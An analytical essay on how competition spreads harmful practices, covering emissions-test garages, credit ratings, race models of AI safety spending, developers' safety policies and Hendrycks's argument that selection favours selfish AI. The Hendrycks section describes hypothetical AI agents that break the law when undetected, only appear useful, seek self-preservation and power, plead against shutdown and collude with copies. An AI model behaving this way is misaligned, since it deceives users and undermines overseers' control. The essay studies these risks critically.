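Competition is therefore most likely to favour a harmful practice when penalties are weak and either buyers cannot see the harm or somebody else suffers it. Otherwise, competition can discourage the practice. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that an employer who refuses to hire qualified people from a particular group has to pay more for labour, which puts the firm at a disadvantage. Shleifer was optimistic about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and he expected richer people to be more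 willing to pay for ethical conduct, including through better law enforcement.

*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* notes that harmful practices can also spread as correlated traits. For example, a firm that grows because of its excellent software may also spread its bullying style of management. Conversely, Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe point out that traits associated with firm growth may fail to become more common, because a firm's characteristics interact and jointly affect its success.

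### Evidence on competition and misconduct

In New York State, private garages carry out the emissions tests that cars must pass, and drivers choose which garage to use. A driver with a dirty car wants it to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

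Many customers wanted leniency, so hidden quality was not the problem here. Price restrictions probably made matters worse, since a garage that could not compete by charging less had more reason to compete by passing more cars. The researchers did not assign competitors to garages at random, so places with many garages could have differed in other ways. But garages lost customers after failing their cars, as one would expect if competition was causing the leniency.

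Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch in a business that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately.

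Experiments can test the effect of competition more directly. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave people the chance to earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. When people decided alone, 46% accepted €10 or less. When a buyer and a seller bargained over the mouse's life, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. But competition wasn't the only difference between the two situations, since a market also lets people share responsibility and see what others do.

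For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, randomly chose 45, and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants among them, or about 400 per design. On average, competition made behaviour worse by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. A randomly chosen person who faced competition would behave worse than one who did not about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference.

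The true effects also varied between designs, by about 1.6 times the average standard error of a single design's estimate, so competition may well have improved behaviour in some of them. A researcher who had run only one of the 45 experiments could easily have reached the wrong general conclusion.

This small average is compatible with the stronger evidence from garages and rating agencies. Participants in a short online experiment don't lose their business if they behave well, and no customers ask them to cheat. The field studies come from markets that meet the conditions for harmful competition unusually well, so they provide little evidence about the average market.

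### The firm as a group

Selection among firms acts on people in groups. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) starts from the fact that profits and losses go to firms. If a salesperson wins a contract because an engineer stayed late to fix the product, the whole firm benefits. Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* compares firms to beehives, which succeed against other hives because their members cooperate.

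Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele (2018) looked for this effect in *The Origins of Human Prosociality*. They used survey questions about whether other people can be trusted, and found four kinds of evidence that competition between groups increases trust:

- Workers in more competitive American industries were more trusting.
- Trust rose in American states where competition increased after the deregulation of banking.
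- German workers became more trusting after moving to more competitive industries.
- In a laboratory experiment, people whose groups faced more competition became more trusting.

The paper presents these results as support for cultural group selection: firms in competitive industries need teamwork to survive, so cooperative norms become common there and workers learn them. The German evidence follows the same people over time, so it does not merely show that trusting people choose competitive industries. The laboratory result may have another explanation. Helping your group makes more sense when it is competing with others, so participants may have cooperated because it benefited them and come to trust each other as a result, without any group displacing another.

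Rivalry inside a firm can undo the effect. Suppose an employee in a team of ten can help her colleagues, which reduces her own output by 1 unit and raises theirs by 5 units in total. If all ten share the team's output equally, she gains 0.4 units from the team's net gain of 4, so even a purely self-interested employee would help. If the firm instead promotes the person with the highest individual output, helping hurts her chances, because her output falls by 1 unit while her nine colleagues' output rises by an average of about 0.56 units each, so she loses about 1.56 units relative to their average.

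In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm (2010) paid people to prepare letters and envelopes, either at a fixed rate or with an additional prize for the best worker. The prize increased effort when only an independent judge assessed the work. When participants assessed each other, those competing for the prize marked their rivals down. People expected this sabotage and worked less hard, so the benefit of the prize disappeared.

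Until 2013, Microsoft's managers had to grade the members of each team against one another, so some received poor grades however well the team had done. Drawing on interviews, Kurt Eichenwald (2012) reported in *Vanity Fair* that strong engineers avoided working together because they did not want to compete for the top grades. Microsoft still remained highly profitable, partly because its products had few close substitutes. A firm that faces little outside competition can survive a good deal of internal conflict.

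Firms can suppress internal rivalry more easily than most other human groups, because managers set pay, choose who joins and can dismiss people who take advantage of others. But cooperation within a firm doesn't necessarily benefit anyone outside it. For example, the staff of a garage that falsifies vehicle tests may trust each other completely, and that trust makes the tests easier to falsify.

### Selection and incentive

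A garage owner who starts passing dirty cars because she fears losing customers is responding to an incentive. This is not selection, because the same owner is in business before and after the change. Selection occurs if lenient garages gain customers from strict ones, if strict garages close, or if other owners copy a lenient garage because it is doing well.

The Price equation can separate selection among garages from changes within them if we treat each garage as a parent and its later self as its offspring. Suppose 100 garages each carry out the same number of tests, and 20 of them are lenient. Over a year, customers move until the lenient garages carry out 24% of the tests. One in eight of the strict garages then becomes lenient, and these newly lenient garages carry out another 9.5% of the tests. The lenient share of tests has risen from 20% to 33.5%. Selection among garages accounts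 for 4 percentage points of that rise, and changes within them account for 9.5.

Incentives may not explain all of the second part. If the owners changed because they copied a lenient neighbour they saw thriving, the practice of leniency spread by selection, even though the garages themselves did not. Leniency did not spread by selection if the owners worked out independently that they lose customers when they fail cars. The figures alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a researcher would need to find out why each owner changed. Bennett and colleagues' results are consistent with a mixture of both.

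Incentives usually act faster than selection. They can change every firm at once, and a manager can respond with a practice that nobody has tried before, whereas selection acts only as variants appear and spread. In an industry with only a few large firms, such as the development of the most advanced AI models, there are few variants to select among, so incentives and imitation probably account for most changes in conduct.

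Selection can have more lasting effects than incentives. If the pressure comes only from incentives, the people in charge may still prefer to behave well and will do so once it no longer puts them at a disadvantage. But when an industry has spent twenty years promoting managers who are comfortable with fraud, a new rule will have to work against their habits and beliefs. The experiments by Huber and colleagues could detect only the effects of incentives, because they measured how people responded to competition and did not let successful participants displace the others.

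A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how quickly conduct can change when incentives do. Industrial plants there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who competed for clients and often falsely reported that a plant was within the limits. For a random group of plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Both systems used the same pool of auditors, so reports could improve without honest auditors first driving dishonest ones out of business.

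## How competition affects AI developers' spending on safety

Safety work uses an AI developer's staff, computing power and time. If a company spends two extra months testing a new model for dangerous abilities, a rival can use those months to release its own model and win customers. Researchers have built formal models of this trade-off to find out when competition makes developers cut back on safety.

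### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

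A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, there are two effects:

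- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain and the loss are equal. This gives

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

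or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. A team with four rivals is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by gambling. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%.

A larger *μ* makes the race safer, because teams then differ so much in skill that skimping on precautions rarely changes the winner. More information generally makes it more dangerous. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

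| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will take risks, because it would probably lose if it were careful. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but a close rival forces it to give up safety to stay ahead.

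More teams generally mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

### When developers copy whoever earns most

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that developers imitate one another, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that teams work out their best choice. Developers from a population of 100 race in pairs. Unsafe developers work faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but each risks a setback that wipes out its payoff. A developer then compares its payoff with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy the other. At the rate of imitation used in the paper's main examples,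 a developer whose payoff is 30 lower has a 95% chance of copying. Selection acts on practices, as it does in the ticket trade.

Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short enough that the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. If the prize is worth 100 per round of safe development, the approximate payoffs are:

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
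|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

At a risk of 60%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so unsafe development spreads and everyone ends up with 30 instead of 50.

The general conditions follow from the same payoffs. Let *v* be the relative speed of unsafe development and *p* the risk of a setback. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe ones also get half each, *v* times as fast, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Everyone is therefore better off with safe development if 1/2 is greater than (1 − *p*)*v*/2, which means

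*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

In a large population, safe development tends to displace unsafe development if its payoffs against the two kinds of rival add up to more. They add up to 1/2 for a safe developer and to (1 − *p*)(*v* + *v*/2) for an unsafe one, so the condition is

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

For *v* = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safe development spreads without regulation. Between the two thresholds, unsafe development spreads and harms the developers themselves. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads but raises the average payoff, so a rule that enforces safety would lower it. At a risk of 20%, for example, the rule would cut the average payoff from 60 to 50.

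In the model, a regulator who detects unsafe work cancels the offender's earnings for that round. This has no effect on either threshold in a short race, because the offender can still win the prize. The penalty has a much larger effect in a long race, where most income comes from earnings along the way. Safe development then usually spreads, but strict monitoring can also discourage small risks that would have been worth taking.

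When more than two developers compete in each race, unsafe development spreads and harms everyone under a wider range of conditions, because one unsafe competitor is enough to beat all the careful ones.

The argument that regulation can backfire depends on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, and find that their results for short races still hold when competitors share the damage. A 20% risk of losing one's investment may be worth taking to develop a product faster, but the same calculation does not justify a 20% risk of killing bystanders.

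### Newer models and an experiment

In both earlier models, developers have little chance to observe a rival's progress and adjust their speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh study. If it is moderate, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not.

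Armstrong and his co-authors found that when teams choose only once, knowing that a rival is close encourages them to take more risks. Information has the opposite effect when teams can keep adjusting, because they can see a rival speed up and respond, which makes cheating less attractive. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety when developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. With enough firms, they continue to race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms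 to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. When there are few firms, giving them more resources can make development safer, so limits on computing power could reduce safety.

People behave somewhat as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played companies racing in pairs. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but the winner could lose everything. The maximum risk of that was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Raising it from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

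The rival's conduct mattered more. When a race was level, players who had just chosen safe development had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if their rival had just chosen it. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests for the effect of falling behind, which was significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). Every participant had a rival, so the experiment does not show how people would have behaved without competition.

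Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. The models followed no common strategy, and presenting the same rules differently could change their choices, so we can learn little about companies from such simulations.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading AI developers publish policies for handling the most serious risks, and some of these policies explicitly take competitors into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if it confirms that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", keep its safeguards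 stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

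The version of July 2026 contains commitments for when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model capable of automating or dramatically speeding up AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
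- If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.

Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, the situation in which the race models predict the strongest pressure to cut corners on safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

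Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The policy change is good evidence that expected competition weakened a promise. It does not show whether Anthropic now spends less on safety, and the new policy also added published risk reports, some of which outside experts review.

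Policies like these resemble a strategy that Han and his co-authors modelled, in which a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. The strategy did not change the outcome of short races, because the rival was already ahead by the time the careful developer responded.

Evidence about testing is patchier. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had pressed its staff to finish safety tests of GPT-4o in about a week to meet a launch date. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites this report in arguing that competition is driving a race to the bottom. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, so rivalry may well have influenced the date, but one rushed launch does not establish a trend. Faster testing is also not always worse. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it now improves models more often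 and has built automated tests to keep up, alongside slower studies by experts.

### Competition for safer products

Competition can also reward safety. A bank that uses AI to answer customers wants a system that follows instructions and does not invent account balances. If its system does invent them, the bank can switch suppliers. Some people therefore argue that developers compete to better align their models with what people intend.

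The early history of chatbots supports this argument. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a language model on people's ratings of its answers. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger that lacked this training. Other developers adopted similar alignment methods, largely because they made models more useful.

Accidents can also be expensive. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. Cruise's rival Waymo continued to expand. This is what one would expect if the market selected for safety, although the accident would not have cost Cruise so much without the regulator's decision.

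Publicity can have a similar effect. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) modelled populations of developers and users in which news coverage damages the reputation of unsafe developers. In the model, safe development could spread, but not if coverage was unreliable or if safety or access to the news cost too much.

These pressures work best on faults that customers notice. A bank using an AI model can count its wrong answers, but it cannot easily tell whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and most victims of such an attack would not be the bank's customers. A developer can therefore spend heavily on making its product reliable while spending too little on preventing catastrophes. The commercial success of alignment methods also does not show which traits customers are selecting for in AI systems.

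Developers' policies can also spread improvements. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a release for this. Under such a policy, a company that finds a cheap way to prevent misuse can raise standards at other companies. Expensive precautions are less likely to spread this way.

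### A population or a few strategists

In the imitation model, 100 developers meet at random, whereas Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the actual race as one among a handful of companies. With so few competitors, each can study the others and plan for what they may do next. Anthropic rewrote its policy in anticipation, before any careless rival had overtaken it, so it was responding to an incentive, and selection among firms played little part.

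Selection could act through investors. Many AI companies lose a lot of money and need new funding to survive, so a company that slows down could lose its investors before it loses its customers. If investors kept moving money from careful developers to careless ones, the industry as a whole would become less careful even if no company changed its policy. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to compare how developers' funding changes after they delay a model or tighten their safeguards, since published safety policies do not show it.

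For the largest developers, models in which each firm anticipates what the others will do are more realistic than models of blind imitation. Imitation probably matters more among the thousands of smaller firms that build products on the large developers' AI systems. Even models of anticipation may exaggerate competitive pressure, since *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most existing work assumes that the winner takes everything. If several AI systems can share the market, a firm that comes second loses much less.

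### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

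In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, as Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. The worry is reasonable, because a company with billions in revenue can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. In several of the race models, having fewer competitors reduces the danger, so a rule could both make development safer and protect established companies.

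It is unclear why the executives support the plan. Bueno de Mesquita notes in UChicago News that firms may favour common rules because the rules relieve them of pressure to sacrifice safety. They might equally favour them because the rules keep newcomers out. Some parts of the plan would do more to keep newcomers out than others. A waiting period before using a much stronger model mainly restricts the leading developers, while heavy paperwork for every developer would mainly burden small ones.

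### Why a common rule differs from a promise

In the race with a 60% risk of a setback, if one developer commits to safety and its rival does not, the safe developer gets 0 and the rival gets 60. If a regulator imposes an expected penalty of 35 on any unsafe developer, an unsafe developer gets 25 against a safe rival and −5 against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets 50 and 0 respectively. Each developer then does better by being safe, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose safety and get 50 each without paying the penalty, instead of the 30 each they would get if both were unsafe and there were no penalty.

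The rule works because it changes every competitor's payoffs at once, like the rule StubHub wanted for ticket fees. The penalty also has to be large enough. With a penalty of 20, a developer facing an unsafe rival would still get 10 by being unsafe and 0 by being safe, so an industry that was already unsafe could stay that way.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much more a common rule could achieve than one company's restraint. The model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering work of building AI and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. When *N* developers race, the required monthly reduction is

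*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves a developer's chance of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers and Gan's figures, this comes to 8.3% a month. Under a rule that sets the same pace for everyone, it is only *r*, or 0.25%, because no developer gains ground on another and together they bear all of the danger.

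| Three developers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All race | 75% |
| One adopts the slower pace alone | 57% |
| All must spend 25% of computing power on safety, with no limit on speed | 54% |
| A common rule sets the slower pace for all | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the table is useful for comparing policies but not for forecasting the risk. Gan also chose *κ* so that racing developers would use half their computing power to make models more capable. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%.

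Compulsory spending on safety has less effect than one might expect because developers respond by speeding up capability research. In the model, when safety's required share of computing power rises from 5% to 25%, developers raise capability research's share from 50% to 75% and use less to serve customers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan concludes that it may reduce the risk but will not slow the race.

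A rule on speed would need inspection, since a company that secretly broke it would gain as much as it would without the rule. Competitors who agree to slow down may also face antitrust questions, but a government rule requires no such agreement. Compulsory insurance is another possibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that insurers would require minimum precautions from every developer they cover. An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed that developers jointly own an insurer and police one another through it.

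### Rivalry between states

A national rule binds only the companies in that country's jurisdiction. If an American developer has to meet a safety requirement and a Chinese rival does not, the American company is at the same disadvantage as one that promised alone to be safe. The American government then has a reason to relax the rule. In terms of levels of selection, national rules limit competition within each country, but competition between countries can still reward the country that moves faster.

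*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both model this competition as a contest between the United States and China. With only two main players, the contest depends more on strategy than on selection. Treating each country as a single player has limits, because companies may cite the foreign threat to press their own government for weaker rules, whether or not the foreign rival is close.

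Anthropic recommends that countries align their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Governments would also need ways to check each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh think their results, including the one about hidden capabilities, may apply to competition between the United States and China.

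## The argument that competition will produce selfish AI systems

A rule that binds every developer can slow a race, but it does not determine which AI systems people will adopt, copy and imitate. Hendrycks argues that selection among systems will by default favour selfish ones, even if some developers build systems that help people. He says earlier warnings about AI often relied on a flaw in the training of a single powerful system. His argument does not depend on such a flaw, because a less scrupulous system from another developer could outcompete a well-designed one.

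### The steps of the argument

Hendrycks makes two main claims: natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and it may become a dominant force in AI development. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many AI systems will exist, and they will differ in their goals, abilities and constraints.
2. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because people and AI systems will copy, modify and imitate what already exists.
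3. Some kinds of system will spread more than others.
4. AI systems will therefore evolve by natural selection.
5. Competition among companies and among militaries will make this selection strong and leave people little power to resist it.
6. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits, and the circumstances in which it favours altruism will not exist between AI systems and people.
7. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish and have little reason to cooperate with people.

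The first four steps are fairly secure because they simply apply Lewontin's conditions to AI, but they show only that some selection will occur. Hendrycks accepts that its strength is an open question. He expects it to be strong if systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if economic or international competition is intense. He offers no formal model to estimate it.

Hendrycks states his conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. In the paper's outline of the argument, he writes that evolutionary forces "could" give the most influential systems selfish tendencies. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) wrote that future AI agents will have such tendencies and that some misalignment is inevitable. The premise that natural selection "may" dominate AI development supports only the claim that these tendencies could arise.

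The claim that people will lose the power to resist depends on a prediction that they will delegate more and more to AI systems. At first a company's staff check everything its AI system does. After months without a correction, they stop checking to save money. If the system has written good advertisements for a year, the company might then let it run a whole marketing campaign, with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Military leaders might delegate even if they understood the danger. Hendrycks imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but expect certain defeat if only the enemy uses them.

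### Agents that break the law when it pays

Hendrycks imagines companies that give AI agents broad goals and some limits on how to pursue them. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can use an illegal method when that seems profitable and safe. Hendrycks expects agents like this to do better because they have more options.

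Suppose each agent handles 100 projects a year, and in five of them an illegal shortcut would save £200,000 per project. If the authorities have a 10% chance of detecting each shortcut and the fine is £1 million, each shortcut has an expected gain of £100,000, which puts the second agent ahead by an expected £500,000 a year. If the chance of detection is 30%, each shortcut has an expected loss of £100,000. A well-informed agent would then obey the law in all 100 projects and do as well as the strict one.

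Extra options do no harm to an agent that judges them correctly, but an agent that mistakes a 30% chance of detection for 10% would lose £500,000 a year. Extra options can also drive away business: a supplier may refuse credit to a company whose agent will cheat whenever it can. The strict agent can therefore gain from its limits if outsiders can verify them. Hendrycks's prediction is thus most plausible for offences that are hard to detect, and for agents whose instructions nobody outside the company can see.

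### Traits that could help a system spread

Hendrycks expects AI systems from different developers to end up with some of the same traits, much as eyes evolved separately in many kinds of animal. He suggests four:

- Being useful: people adopt products that work.
- Only appearing useful: people who train a system reward the answers they believe are right, so it may learn to tell them what they expect to hear.
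- Self-preservation: if one system is easy to switch off and another is built into a company's daily operations, the company is more likely to keep the second.
- Power-seeking: a system with more money and influence can achieve more for its owner, and can also persuade or pressure people to keep using it.

Charm could also help an AI system survive. People may grow attached to a system that is funny or imitates a dead relative, and object when someone wants to shut it down. They might also object if a system pleads not to be turned off, whether or not it feels anything.

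Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. In the 2010s, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and could master other games too, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Developers gave up transparency in return for performance. This lack of transparency makes a system harder to oversee, but it doesn't make the system deceptive or power-seeking.

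The most extreme version of the argument concerns systems that can rewrite their own goals. A system that values anything besides its own propagation will use resources on those other goals, so Hendrycks expects systems that value only propagation to displace the rest, which he calls "fitness convergence". This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a system that cared about people could also put all its resources into propagation while the competition lasted, knowing that it couldn't help them if it disappeared. The two kinds of system would behave alike until one of them had resources to spare, though people might benefit little in the meantime.

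### Whether cooperation would protect people

Evolution can produce cooperation, as when vampire bats feed hungry companions or people help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms thought to produce such behaviour and concludes that they are unlikely to protect people from AI systems.

Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. According to Martin Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), which Hendrycks cites, it can evolve if

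*w* > *c* / *b*

where *w* is the chance that the same two individuals will meet again, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit of receiving help. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, since individuals known to be helpful receive more help from others. The condition is the same, except that *w* becomes the chance of knowing the other individual's reputation.

If the help received in return is worth three times what the helper gives up, reciprocity needs a chance of more than 33%. If it is worth only 1.1 times as much, the chance has to exceed 91%, and if it is worth less than the helper gives up, reciprocity cannot work. Hendrycks expects the value of human help to fall in this way as AI systems become more capable. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks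 wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, adds that involving people in decisions would slow AI systems down.

Unlike ravens, people own power stations, chip factories and bank accounts. As long as people control things that an AI system needs, it gains by keeping their goodwill, even if it is better than they are at every task. The argument about reciprocity therefore depends on the prediction that competition will lead people to hand over that control.

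Hendrycks misstates the condition for kin selection. He writes that it happens only "when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness", but Hamilton's rule requires the cost divided by the benefit to be less than relatedness. The mistake does not affect his conclusion about people, because no costly help can satisfy the rule if an AI system's relatedness to people is zero.

He also expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another over people, since they are much more similar to each other than to us. This is less certain, because relatedness depends on how similar two individuals are compared with the rest of the competing population. Two copies of the same model can be closely related, but an AI system's average relatedness to its competitors is zero. Kin selection could therefore lead copies of one model to help each other against rival models, without uniting AI systems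 in general against people.

Hendrycks thinks group selection would not favour groups of people and AI systems over groups of AI systems alone once people add nothing to a group's performance. Group selection might even make matters worse, since it can favour hostility towards outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack outsiders. Whether people would be outsiders depends on which groups compete. If the competing groups are companies that people own and work in, selection between them favours AI systems that work well with people, at least while people still contribute.

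Hendrycks doubts that greater intelligence would make AI systems kinder. Greater intelligence would protect people in this way only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for human beings, and AI systems acted on them. A system that tried to maximise total pleasure in the world, for instance, might replace people with machines that need less space and energy.

### Whether AI systems vary enough

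Selection needs variation, and Hendrycks expects many different AI systems even though only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. He argues that armies, companies and private users will adapt general models to their own needs, and that a group of varied systems usually makes more accurate decisions than a single one.

Selection can change how common a trait is only if systems vary in that trait. If every model on the market is equally prone to flattery, selection among them cannot make flattery more or less common, however much they differ in price or speed. Selection is also slow while a trait is rare. If a trait gives systems a 10% advantage in each round of copying, one round raises its share to 52.4% if it starts at 50%, but only to 1.1% if it starts at 1%.

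A trait that gains little in each round of copying can still spread quickly if the rounds are short. With the same 10% advantage, a trait takes about 48 rounds to go from 1% to 50%. That is 24 years if a round takes six months, as it might for a major new model, but less than a year if it takes a week. Hendrycks relies heavily on this difference, since AI systems could eventually go through many generations in one human generation.

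People can change their instructions to a model weekly or even daily, and these instructions may by themselves supply enough variation for selection to act on. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. Agents answered arithmetic problems, and altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers, and had fallen from 37% to 10% in one that charged agents for the text they produced.

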